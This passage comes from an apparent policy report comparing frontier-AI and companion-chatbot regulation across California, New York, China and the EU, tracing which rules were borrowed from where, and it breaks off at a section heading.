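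### How California wrote SB 53

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, both of which had been in SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener added the transparency duties the month after the expert report came out. That was July 2025, when the Commission also published the finished code.

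Legislators copied five of SB 53's opening findings from the report's numbered principles, shortening them but often keeping the wording. One principle calls "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments for transparency. The matching finding is the same sentence without "third-party evaluations", and the law does not require outside evaluations. Developers only have to describe how they use third parties.

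The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the Senate's final vote, credits the expert report. It also prints a letter in which the bill's supporters describe its central duty as in line with companies' voluntary commitments. Neither the staff nor the supporters mention the EU or China. Californian staff had quoted the AI Act at length in their analysis of the labelling bill, so the omission is some evidence that they did not use the EU code as a model for SB 53.

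European influence could still have come through the report. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the AI Act and the Seoul commitments, and name China among the governments starting to set global standards. They recommend that California align new transparency rules with existing ones, possibly including those in other jurisdictions, to spare companies duplicate work. SB 53 loosely follows this advice by having developers explain how they incorporate international standards into their plans.

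OpenAI also proposed a much closer connection to the EU. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final act lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty through equivalent federal rules, but has no similar provision for European ones. OpenAI was already preparing to comply with the EU code and asked California to recognise it, as the Brussels effect would lead us to expect, but the state declined.

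CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter of the EU's code might shape global expectations for frontier AI. SB 53 shows little sign of this, as it lacks the code's most distinctive features, such as the forecasts of when a model will reach a new tier, the unredacted copy for the regulator and the graded deadlines for reporting.

### New York copies California twice

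New York legislators copied directly from California's vetoed SB 1047 in the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 required a "safety and security protocol" and a yearly outside audit, and it banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The New York State Senate's text defined that harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

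The original act also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same period as in SB 1047, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls aggressive. New York's financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, and the GDPR sets the same limit for data breaches, so the number alone would not be enough to identify a source. But the New York act also shares wording with SB 1047. Its 72 hours start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, a phrase that SB 1047 contained.

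The amendments that Governor Hochul had agreed with legislators became law on 27 March 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares them with SB 53. The amendments replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", which has a lower threshold of 50 people, and removed the audit and the ban on release. The amended act lists the same ten topics for a safety plan as SB 53, in the same order.

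New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added several rules. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay towards the cost of supervision. A new office in the financial regulator will receive the reports and can write further rules, a power that no Californian agency has under SB 53. New York also removed its specific protection for whistleblowers, although its general labour law still protects employees who report serious dangers to the public.

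Newsom had invited this kind of copying. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes his signing statement, which offered the law as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". That wording closely follows the expert report. A tally of governments that have independently chosen this kind of law should therefore count California and New York as one decision, with small changes.

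### Testing the common source

If the EU and California both drew on the companies' frameworks, their rules should be more alike on subjects the companies had covered than on those the companies had left out. The texts fit this pattern well.

| Subject | In the Seoul commitments? | EU code and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that the company sets itself | Yes | Both |
| Protections tied to those thresholds | Yes | Both |
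| Part played by outside evaluators | Yes | Both, though only the EU requires them |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Both |
| Internal governance | Yes | Both |
| Deadlines for reporting incidents | No | Different |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Different |
| Penalties | No | Different |

Under both texts, the company decides how much risk is too much. This is unusual, because governments normally set that limit themselves when they regulate drugs or buildings. Two legislatures would be unlikely to choose this arrangement independently unless companies were already working that way.

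California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently. New York's amended act repeats the sentence almost exactly. SB 53 also covers how developers protect "unreleased model weights", a phrase that appears in the Seoul commitments and in companies' earlier pledges to the White House in July 2023.

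Companies made these promises under pressure from the White House, the British government and non-profits such as METR. Bengio, Anderljung and their colleagues knew the literature on these promises well and brought its ideas into the EU code. Supporters of SB 53 then argued that the bill asked for little more than companies were already doing, which made it easier to pass. The company frameworks can therefore explain most of the overlap between the EU code and SB 53 without California having copied the code, though the evidence doesn't rule out some direct influence through the experts who worked on both.

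### China's voluntary versions

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and be more open about their safety measures. The pledge came seven months after the Seoul commitments, and one company signed both, so the organisers must have known about the earlier text. But the Chinese pledge doesn't include the most distinctive part of the Seoul commitments, which was that each company would name a threshold at which it would stop.

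The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI is much closer to the Western ones. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings, and a companion report covers tests of models for dangers such as cyberattacks, manipulation, self-replication and deception. The framework was published in the same month as the EU code, so neither finished text can be based on the other, although the EU's drafts had been public since November 2024.

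A shared source is more likely here too. Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, had met in Beijing in March 2024 and jointly proposed red lines for AI that covered self-replication, deception and help with weapons. The word "intolerable" also appears in the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai laboratory was working with a consultancy that specialises in international cooperation on AI safety, which makes it less likely that the laboratory thought of thresholds by itself.

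Some of the Western measures would also fit China poorly. Rules on guarding unreleased weights, for example, protect less when a company intends to publish them. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts twelve Chinese organisations that had trained models with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, and all twelve had released the weights of at least one such model. In the United States, only two of the six such developers had.

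China's official texts have developed in their own way. TC260's framework warns of weapons and of AI escaping human control, but it is guidance and does not require companies to publish safety plans. The binding incident rules are general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025 the CAC has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other companies to report them within four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than the American and European ones, but the rules would not clearly cover an AI model that deceived its developer without causing a security breach.

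In the summer of 2026, according to eNCA, President Xi called for "early warning, and emergency response systems" for AI, and Premier Li Qiang warned that the world risks losing control of such technologies. Xi used the vocabulary of China's emergency planning, from which TC260 also took its risk levels. If the CAC writes incident rules for AI models, the obvious domestic template is its cybersecurity rules, which set deadlines in hours according to the incident's grade. A 15-day limit or a duty to publish a safety plan would suggest that it had drawn on foreign rules.

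### Access, audits and enforcement in 2026

The US federal government has focused on getting early access to models. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The system has an American precedent in the August 2024 agreements by OpenAI and Anthropic to let a federal institute test their models before release. Britain's AI Safety Institute had been seeking the same kind of access since 2023, so those agreements may partly reflect British influence.

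The EU and China also have checks before release, but neither system closely matches the American one, in which officials want to examine the model itself, largely for its hacking abilities. The EU code requires a company to have approved its safety plan at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The CAC's assessment of a public chatbot focuses on the content of its answers.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of major AI companies signed a White House accord that promised independent audits and oversight by company boards. eNCA reports that the accord has no penalties, although President Trump called it "morally binding". California and New York had each considered compulsory audits and dropped them. The EU code already asks signatories for outside evaluation and board-level responsibility for risk, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed it, so similar promises in the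 US would have required little more of them. If the code influenced the accord in this way, that would be a Brussels effect through companies. But many industries treat audits and board oversight as good corporate governance, so the match is only suggestive.

Congress had passed no AI law of this kind by October 2026. Its members have proposed the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, and the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, as Cooley notes. Federal drafters can easily find a foreign model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, for example, compares the state bills with the AI Act and companies' own frameworks, and finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. Borrowing would show in those definitions. Defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would suggest California's influence, while a separate category for harmful manipulation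 or reporting deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days would suggest the EU's.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate the models, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU took the practice of setting fines as a share of turnover from its own competition and platform laws. Even so, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier".

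## Rules for AI companions

New York, California and China all regulated AI companions between May 2025 and April 2026. AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative and remember what the user has told them. All three sets of rules require companies to interrupt long conversations with a reminder and to respond when a user talks about suicide. China's CAC published its draft 75 days after California's governor signed that state's law and 52 days after New York's took effect. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, write that the similarities "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt the parts they find useful. They cite no document or interview showing that this happened with the companion rules.

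### How two states came to write the same reminder

Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced New York's bill on 13 March 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) would have required a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, in capitals of at least sixteen points, stating that the companion was "a computer program and not a human being" and could not feel emotion. Legislators passed a milder version in the state budget that May, and it took effect on 5 November. The law lets operators choose their own wording and is enforced by the attorney general, whereas the bill would have let injured people sue. Alex Bores, another Assembly member, told a public radio station that the reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attached to a machine (BTPM, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors*, 2025).

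In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. By 28 March the bill also required a notice at the start and every three hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The two enacted laws word this requirement almost identically. New York requires the notice "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions", and California's phrase differs only in having "companion chatbot" instead of "AI companion". Both laws also forbid a company to run a companion without a protocol for suicidal users, and both describe that protocol with the phrase "including, but not limited to" or a close variant, followed by a referral to "crisis service providers". Legislators working separately would hardly have written all of this, so either one state copied the other or both adapted the same model text. The two laws therefore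 count as one decision about how to regulate companions.

Californian staff mentioned neither New York's bill nor any Chinese rule in their analyses of April and July 2025, although China's limits on children's gaming had been world news in 2021. The omission of Chinese rules is weaker evidence against Chinese influence because staff also left out New York's bill, which they could have credited with no downside. They may have left out other sources too.

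The analyses do show what prompted the legislators to act. Both describe the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, and whose mother sued the company that October. Both also describe a Texas lawsuit over a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) also describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. Staff cited California's 2018 bot law and a 2024 law against addictive social media feeds as legal precedents. These events and laws are enough to explain why California acted, without any influence from foreign rules.

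Legislators made SB 243 much narrower before Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. Early versions would have barred companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that this restricted speech without good evidence of addiction, and legislators removed the ban. They also removed outside audits, which the technology industry opposed. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the signed text, requires the three-hour reminder only for users whom the company knows to be minors. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

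Neither state's records include a reason for the three-hour interval. Californian staff cited a figure of about two hours a day for the average Character.AI user, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would not reach most people.

### China's draft and final rules

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covered any public service that simulates human personality and engages in "emotional interaction" with people. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

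| | New York | California | Chinese draft | Chinese final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | At the start, at most once a day | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | General notice, and pop-ups on signs of dependence |
| Reminder during long use | Every three hours, all users | Every three hours, known minors | After two hours, all users | After two hours |
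| Suicidal users | Detect and refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service; publish the protocol; report yearly from July 2027 | Prepared replies; human takeover; contact a guardian or emergency contact | Intervention in cases of extreme distress |
| Minors | No separate rule | Measures against sexual content | Guardian's consent and controls; minor mode | No virtual partners or relatives; minor mode |
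| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users; at least $1,000 per violation | Warnings, correction orders, suspension | The same, with fines added |

The draft required a human employee to take over the conversation once a user clearly stated an intention to die, and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Neither American state's rules on suicide require anything similar. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The draft also required companies to get separate consent before training models on a user's conversations, a subject the two state laws leave to general privacy law.

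Xin Yanyan (2026) compares the draft with the two American laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and notes several changes in the final text. The CAC had planned to let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent, but instead banned companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. It dropped guardians' right to have a child's chat history deleted and a rule against imitating the relatives of elderly users, and it added fines. Xin does not list the human takeover among the changes, but summaries of the final text do not mention it, including Xin's own in an August interview with Legal Affairs Reference (*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026).

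The CAC also narrowed the final text to cover only "continuous" emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are excluded if they involve no such interaction, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). This brought the rules closer to SB 243, which covers chatbots that can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and excludes customer service, productivity tools and technical help. SB 243's final text had been public for six months by then, so the CAC could have taken the idea from it.

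But the same complaint had arisen in both places. American trade groups told Californian legislators that the bill would burden general-purpose models, and the legislators then added most of the exclusions. Before China's final text appeared, Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would not impose such heavy duties on every chatbot, because it would not want to damage the country's AI companies. Without the public comments, outsiders can't tell whether a company, a ministry or a reader of Californian law suggested the change.

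The boundary remains unclear in practice. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reports that China's three leading AI companies removed custom characters made purely for companionship but did not change their general assistants. According to The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026), monthly downloads of two specialised apps, Xingye and Maoxiang, had already fallen by about 95 per cent from their peak, partly because users could get similar conversations from general-purpose chatbots.

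### Chinese precedents in games and phones

Chinese regulators have long required timed interruptions. In 2007 they required online games to halve a minor's in-game rewards after three hours of play in a day, stop them after five, and show warnings on the screen. In August 2021 they limited minors to one hour of online gaming, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Video apps introduced a "youth mode" from 2019, and the State Council's 2023 regulation on protecting minors online made such a mode a general requirement. The CAC's August 2023 draft on minor mode for phones would have capped use by 16- and 17-year-olds at two hours a day, a loose precedent for the two-hour figure in the companion rules.

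Article 1 of the final companion rules names the 2023 regulation as one of their legal bases (translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The draft also named the regulation and took over minor mode with its guardian controls. An automatic switch to minor mode for users the company suspects are children also fits this tradition, and neither American law has one.

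Chinese officials had domestic reasons to extend these controls to chatbots. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The 2023 measures on generative AI already contained a vague instruction to prevent addiction.

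These precedents explain the limits for minors almost completely, but they explain less well why the reminder also applies to adults, whom the gaming rules did not cover. That extension may have been influenced by New York's law, which covers adults and was in force when the draft came out. However, the CAC's 2021 recommendation rules had already barred companies from using algorithms that lead users of any age into addiction, so the CAC could have extended a children's reminder to everyone without drawing on New York's law.

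### American deaths in the Chinese debate

The suicide provisions have a weaker domestic background. Singer and Sheehan found no Chinese case as widely publicised as the American ones, and report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.AI lawsuit. They say this attention led TC260 to include "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction" in its safety framework of September 2025. The draft rules followed three months later. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that extreme incidents reported in the media had made regulation more urgent, but did not name any.

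Xin's article opens its history with the Florida case and describes the Belgian one, as the Californian staff did, so California legislators and experts in China were reacting to some of the same news. This suggests independent convergence, because news reports give lawmakers a reason to act but no legal text to copy. Shared news can still make laws look alike, because lawmakers who have just read about a teenager's death will want chatbots to detect suicidal remarks and refer the user to someone who can help.

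Both governments may also have based the remedy on existing company practice. Californian staff observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected signs of self-harm and directed users to crisis services.

American research probably also helped shape Chinese thinking about addictive design. In August 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that companion apps often respond to a user's goodbye with guilt or pressure to stay. Article 18 of the CAC's draft requires services to make it easy to leave a conversation and to stop when the user asks, including by typing a keyword. Xin links the study to Article 18, and the two are similar enough that the study could have inspired the rule. But Xin did not draft the rules, and the CAC had already regulated obstacles to leaving or switching off services. Neither New York nor California has an exit rule, so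 the CAC had no American statute to copy.

### Whether there was time to borrow

The drafters had more time to study the American bills than the gap of 52 or 75 days suggests. New York's bill had been public for more than nine months when the CAC published its draft, and SB 243 for almost eleven. A Chinese scholar could follow the process closely: in footnotes, Xin cites the two Californian committee analyses by date and compares SB 243's first version with its last. Xin consulted these pages in early February 2026, after the draft appeared, so the footnotes prove that Chinese experts had access to the records, but not that the drafters used them.

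The CAC probably settled the overall design before the American laws were final. TC260 had named the problem a month before Newsom signed SB 243, and the agency's earlier AI rules took many months to prepare. Still, seven or eight weeks would have been enough to add a clause or change a number. If the drafters took the reminder from the American texts, they changed three hours to two and told users to pause, which is closer to a gaming warning than to New York's notice. California's version does both. The Chinese and American rules therefore share the idea of a timed reminder, which China already had, but not the arbitrary number of hours.

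The Chinese wording shows no clear sign of translation either. The notice that a user is dealing with AI "and not a natural person" resembles the American phrases, but there are few other ways to say this. The CAC's draft contains none of the most distinctive parts of the American texts, such as the early Californian bill's provision on unpredictable rewards or the exact sentence in New York's text.

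Official explanations add little evidence. Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), a state press article with comments from two Chinese experts, mentions no foreign law. Promoters of the Labeling Measures had readily cited foreign precedents, though not California's law. The omission here may therefore mean that the CAC had fewer foreign models in mind, or only that American state laws were again of little use as precedents.

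A stronger candidate for American influence is the change that the CAC made for minors between the draft and the final text. Several Americans had proposed or taken the same step by then:

- In California, AB 1064 would have classed companions likely to make a child emotionally attached as a "prohibited risk". Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243.
- In October 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.
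- In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.
- In January 2026 a New York senator introduced the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

The CAC moved from consent to prohibition in the months after these events, and its officials could easily have heard of them, so it could have borrowed the idea from the US. But the American proposals don't include the final text's category of "virtual relatives" and partners, and no official has explained the change. China also has its own habit of banning risky online services for minors outright. In 2022, for example, regulators barred minors from sending money to livestreamers. For the rules as a whole, it is more likely that China arrived at similar ones independently, partly in response to the same news, with some American influence on the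 experts who advised on them.

Future revisions may borrow more openly from abroad. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the final text for unclear definitions and a crude way of identifying vulnerable users. They recommend drawing on foreign experience to fix this, including by considering a user's mental state.

### The EU's partial equivalent

The EU has no law specifically on companions. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. It does not require timed reminders or impose any duty towards suicidal users. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* compares Article 50 with the Chinese and American rules. Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their age or disability, but only where it distorts their behaviour and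 causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion that merely encourages a lonely adult to keep talking would probably be legal.

Neither EU provision came from the companion laws, because the Commission had proposed versions of both in April 2021. The EU provisions may have influenced the companion laws, but this is hard to establish. California's exception for adults who would not be misled works much like the exception in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, and legislators added it more than a year after the Act became law. But the "reasonable person" test it uses is one of the oldest in American law, so the drafters did not need a European source.

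European politicians have since moved towards stricter limits. In November 2025, a month before the CAC's draft, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with an exception for younger teenagers whose parents agree. The Commission also consulted that year on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on addictive and manipulative design, which would be the obvious place for a reminder rule.

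### An American argument for following China

In July 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, argued in *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* that the United States should do the same (FDD, 2026). The article appeared two days before the Chinese rules took effect and more than a year after New York's law, so it cannot explain any existing American rule. But it shows that rivalry can give Americans a reason to cite Chinese law. A legislator who wanted tighter limits on companions could now argue that China, a competitor, protects its population better, and would lose little by admitting that the idea came from there.

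## Foreign comments on the EU AI Act and on China's generative AI rules

Foreign governments and companies can also write directly to a law's drafters to request changes before it is final. If the text then changes as they asked, their request may be the cause, but this is weak evidence when domestic companies wanted the same thing. A request that only a foreigner would have reason to make is better evidence.

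Drafters may also change a text because they learned something useful from a foreign comment, such as that a requirement is technically impossible, or because they were under pressure from a sender who could retaliate, for instance with tariffs. The new wording may look the same in both cases, so the sender's arguments and the timing are better evidence of the reason for the change.

### Who replied to the Commission

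The Commission counted replies from 1,215 people and organisations to the consultation on its 2020 White Paper, including 352 companies and business associations. About 84 per cent of the business replies came from inside the EU, so only roughly 56 came from American, Chinese and all other foreign businesses combined. The Commission received another 304 comments after it published its proposal for the Act in April 2021.

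These counts understate foreign interest, because companies can reply through their European offices or a Brussels association. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Brussels, wrote its first position paper on the Act in July 2021 and then proposed amendments. It wanted most providers to keep assessing their own systems. It also expected the Act to "serve as an anchor for policy proposals in other countries and regions", which gave its members a reason to care about the text beyond their European sales. The US Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for common standards in an appeal to the EU commissioners who co-chaired the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for aligning policy.

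European companies wanted lighter rules too. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 replies to the 2020 consultation from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other bodies in the EU. Every type of respondent supported some mandatory rules, but businesses worried less about AI than other respondents did and preferred laxer regulation. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Any general softening of the Act therefore had European supporters, and isn't by itself evidence of foreign influence.

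### The American paper of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States sent comments on the draft AI Act to the Commission and to selected officials in some EU capitals. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported that the comments followed much of the feedback Washington had given EU lawmakers that March. The US government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unofficial diplomatic document, responds to a draft by the Czech government, which then held the Council presidency. Three of its requests can be traced through the later texts. Arnold & Porter's *Europe's AI Act Moves Forward* (2023) records that the Council adopted its position that December.

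| US request | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave simple rule-based software out of the definition of AI | Covers machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches | Moves close to the OECD definition | Uses the OECD's revised wording; a recital leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people |
| Let films disclose deepfakes in the credits | Exempts evidently creative works | Requires a disclosure that does not hamper the display of the work | Keeps a version of Parliament's rule |
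| Define when access to source code is "necessary", and allow appeals | Access only if necessary and if other checks have failed | Replaces source code with the trained model and its parameters | Keeps the Council's two conditions, without a definition |

The final Act meets the first two requests in substance, but others also had reasons to make them. The Commission's 2021 proposal already protected artistic freedom in its deepfake rule, and European film-makers had as much to lose from captions as Hollywood did. The United States and the EU both took part in the OECD discussions that produced the new definition. American officials had offered the EU a definition from US rules on federal use of AI, but EU legislators didn't adopt it.

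A US request about police cooperation is stronger evidence. The draft exempted foreign public authorities that used AI under "international agreements" for law enforcement and judicial cooperation. US officials objected that much of this cooperation happens without a formal agreement, and that the exemption didn't cover border control. They warned that many American agencies would "likely stop sharing" in high-risk areas rather than risk exposing their methods. The final Act exempts authorities working under "international cooperation or agreements", provided they offer adequate safeguards, but the exemption still doesn't cover border control.

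Ordinary companies probably wouldn't have asked for that change. European police forces may have wanted it too, because they depend on American information. The warning about sharing is the closest the paper comes to pressure. Most of the rest is argument, and some of it, such as a correction to the grammar of one article, reads like a colleague's notes on a draft.

EU legislators turned down several other requests. They did not give foreign governments a place on the AI Board, which coordinates national regulators, or give companies a right to appeal against being classed as high-risk. The United States wanted police to be able to use live facial recognition against "credible" threats instead of "specific" ones, but the final Act kept "specific". Legislators did drop "digital sovereignty" from the article on standards after US officials asked them to delete or define it, and they told standards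 bodies to take account of existing international standards.

### China's objections at the World Trade Organization

China used a more formal channel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product rules and the procedures for checking that products comply. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, explains how it works:

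1. A government planning a technical rule that could significantly affect trade publishes a notice, unless the rule follows an international standard.
2. It notifies the WTO secretariat of the products covered and the purpose of the rule, early enough for others to comment.
3. Other members can ask for the text and send written comments. The government must allow reasonable time, discuss the comments on request and take them into account, though it does not have to accept them.
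4. A member that is still dissatisfied can raise a "specific trade concern" before the other members in committee.

By July 2024 members had sent more than 54,000 notifications and raised 835 concerns under the agreement, but these had led to only 11 disputes.

The EU notified the draft AI Act on 11 November 2021, and China raised a concern in March 2022, calling the definition of an AI system too broad and asking the EU to remove regulators' access to source code. The EU replied that the definition was technology-neutral and took account of the OECD's, and that authorities would have to make a reasoned request to see any code. From November 2022 China also questioned the procedures for checking compliance and the size of the fines. The EU answered that the checks followed existing product laws and the fines followed the GDPR.

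The later changes only partly match what China asked for. Legislators narrowed the definition, but they moved it towards the OECD text that the EU had already cited in its defence. They kept access to source code. They cut the maximum fine for most breaches from 4 to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but raised it for banned practices from 6 to 7 per cent. They would have had little reason to raise the highest fine if they had been answering China's complaint about proportionality.

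The timing also limited what the Commission could concede. It notified the Act more than six months after proposing it, when Parliament and the Council already controlled the text. The EU described the same constraint in a reply to China about a later proposal on product rules. It defended another definition as technologically neutral and said that by then only the legislators could change the proposal.

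da Fonseca Azevedo finds the committee's discussions superficial and notes that governments settle many concerns in private, without publishing the result. A Chinese request could therefore have succeeded without leaving a public trace. China does use the procedure regularly. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists it as the only member raising a concern about the EU's draft cybersecurity rules for digital products that June.

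The WTO agreement applies to goods, and members have never settled whether AI is a good or a service. The EU avoided the question by notifying the Act under a code for information technology. A government that sees its AI rules as rules on services has less reason to notify them. Most of the CAC's AI rules regulate online services, though China did notify its labelling standard.

### Why regulators' access to source code is limited

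Both China and the United States objected to source-code access, but the first limits on it came from inside the Commission. In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) announced a study by Kristina Irion, a law professor there. Irion had concluded that the EU's position in trade talks limited its ability to regulate AI. The EU was seeking a WTO clause that would stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, with exceptions. Such clauses are increasingly common in trade agreements.

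Irion later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom-of-information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a Euractiv report, they include several requests about the draft Act from the trade department to the department writing it. The report concludes that the Commission restricted access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. The April 2021 proposal then allowed authorities to see the code only where necessary and after a reasoned request.

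Euractiv reported in 2022 that the French presidency of the Council had introduced access to source code that May, but the Commission's proposal already included it, and China had objected to it in March 2022. By October 2022 the Council's draft allowed access only if two conditions were met. In the final Act, these are that access is necessary and that tests and documents have proved insufficient. The second condition came after the first Chinese and American comments, so either could have prompted it, but the trade department's earlier requests had already sought changes in the same direction.

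The EU was keeping a commitment it had made in trade agreements, which does not fit very well with either pressure or learning. But the idea was partly American in origin. The United States put a ban on forced disclosure of source code into the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, and promoted similar clauses until it withdrew its support for them at the WTO in October 2023. American trade policy may therefore have influenced the AI Act more through the EU's trade agreements than through the 2022 paper.

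The Commission was slow to release the evidence. In 2023 it identified 14 documents on the Act held by its trade department, refused to release two and withheld parts of two others, arguing that the withheld material could help the EU's partners in talks on WTO e-commerce rules. It gave wider access in September 2024, after the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, according to the ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*. The ombudsman accepted that some passages could stay secret.

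Despite foreign objections, the final Act lets the Commission request source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (2026) reported that draft enforcement rules would also cover model weights and the computers that host the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

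### OpenAI and general-purpose models

American companies and the US government made similar arguments about general-purpose AI. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022. The company argued in it that GPT-3, its language model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and suggested relying on the labelling duty instead. Tallberg and colleagues cite the *Time* report as an example of companies that call for regulation while lobbying to reduce it.

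A month after OpenAI's paper, US officials told the EU that suppliers of general-purpose AI often can't see how customers use it. They argued that making every supplier manage the risks of all uses would be burdensome and sometimes impossible. This is a claim about how the technology works, so legislators could have accepted it because they found it true.

As OpenAI wanted, the final Act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk in itself, but it gives developers of these models separate duties that OpenAI had not asked for. Developers must give documentation to companies that build on their models, with protection for trade secrets. The United States had wanted legislators to remove or clarify a similar duty. In late 2023, the strongest opponents of binding rules for these models were France, Germany and Italy, which wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. France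 had its own promising developer, Mistral. By then European governments were pressing for much of what American companies wanted, so it is hard to attribute the result to either the governments or the companies.

### The American letter against the code of practice

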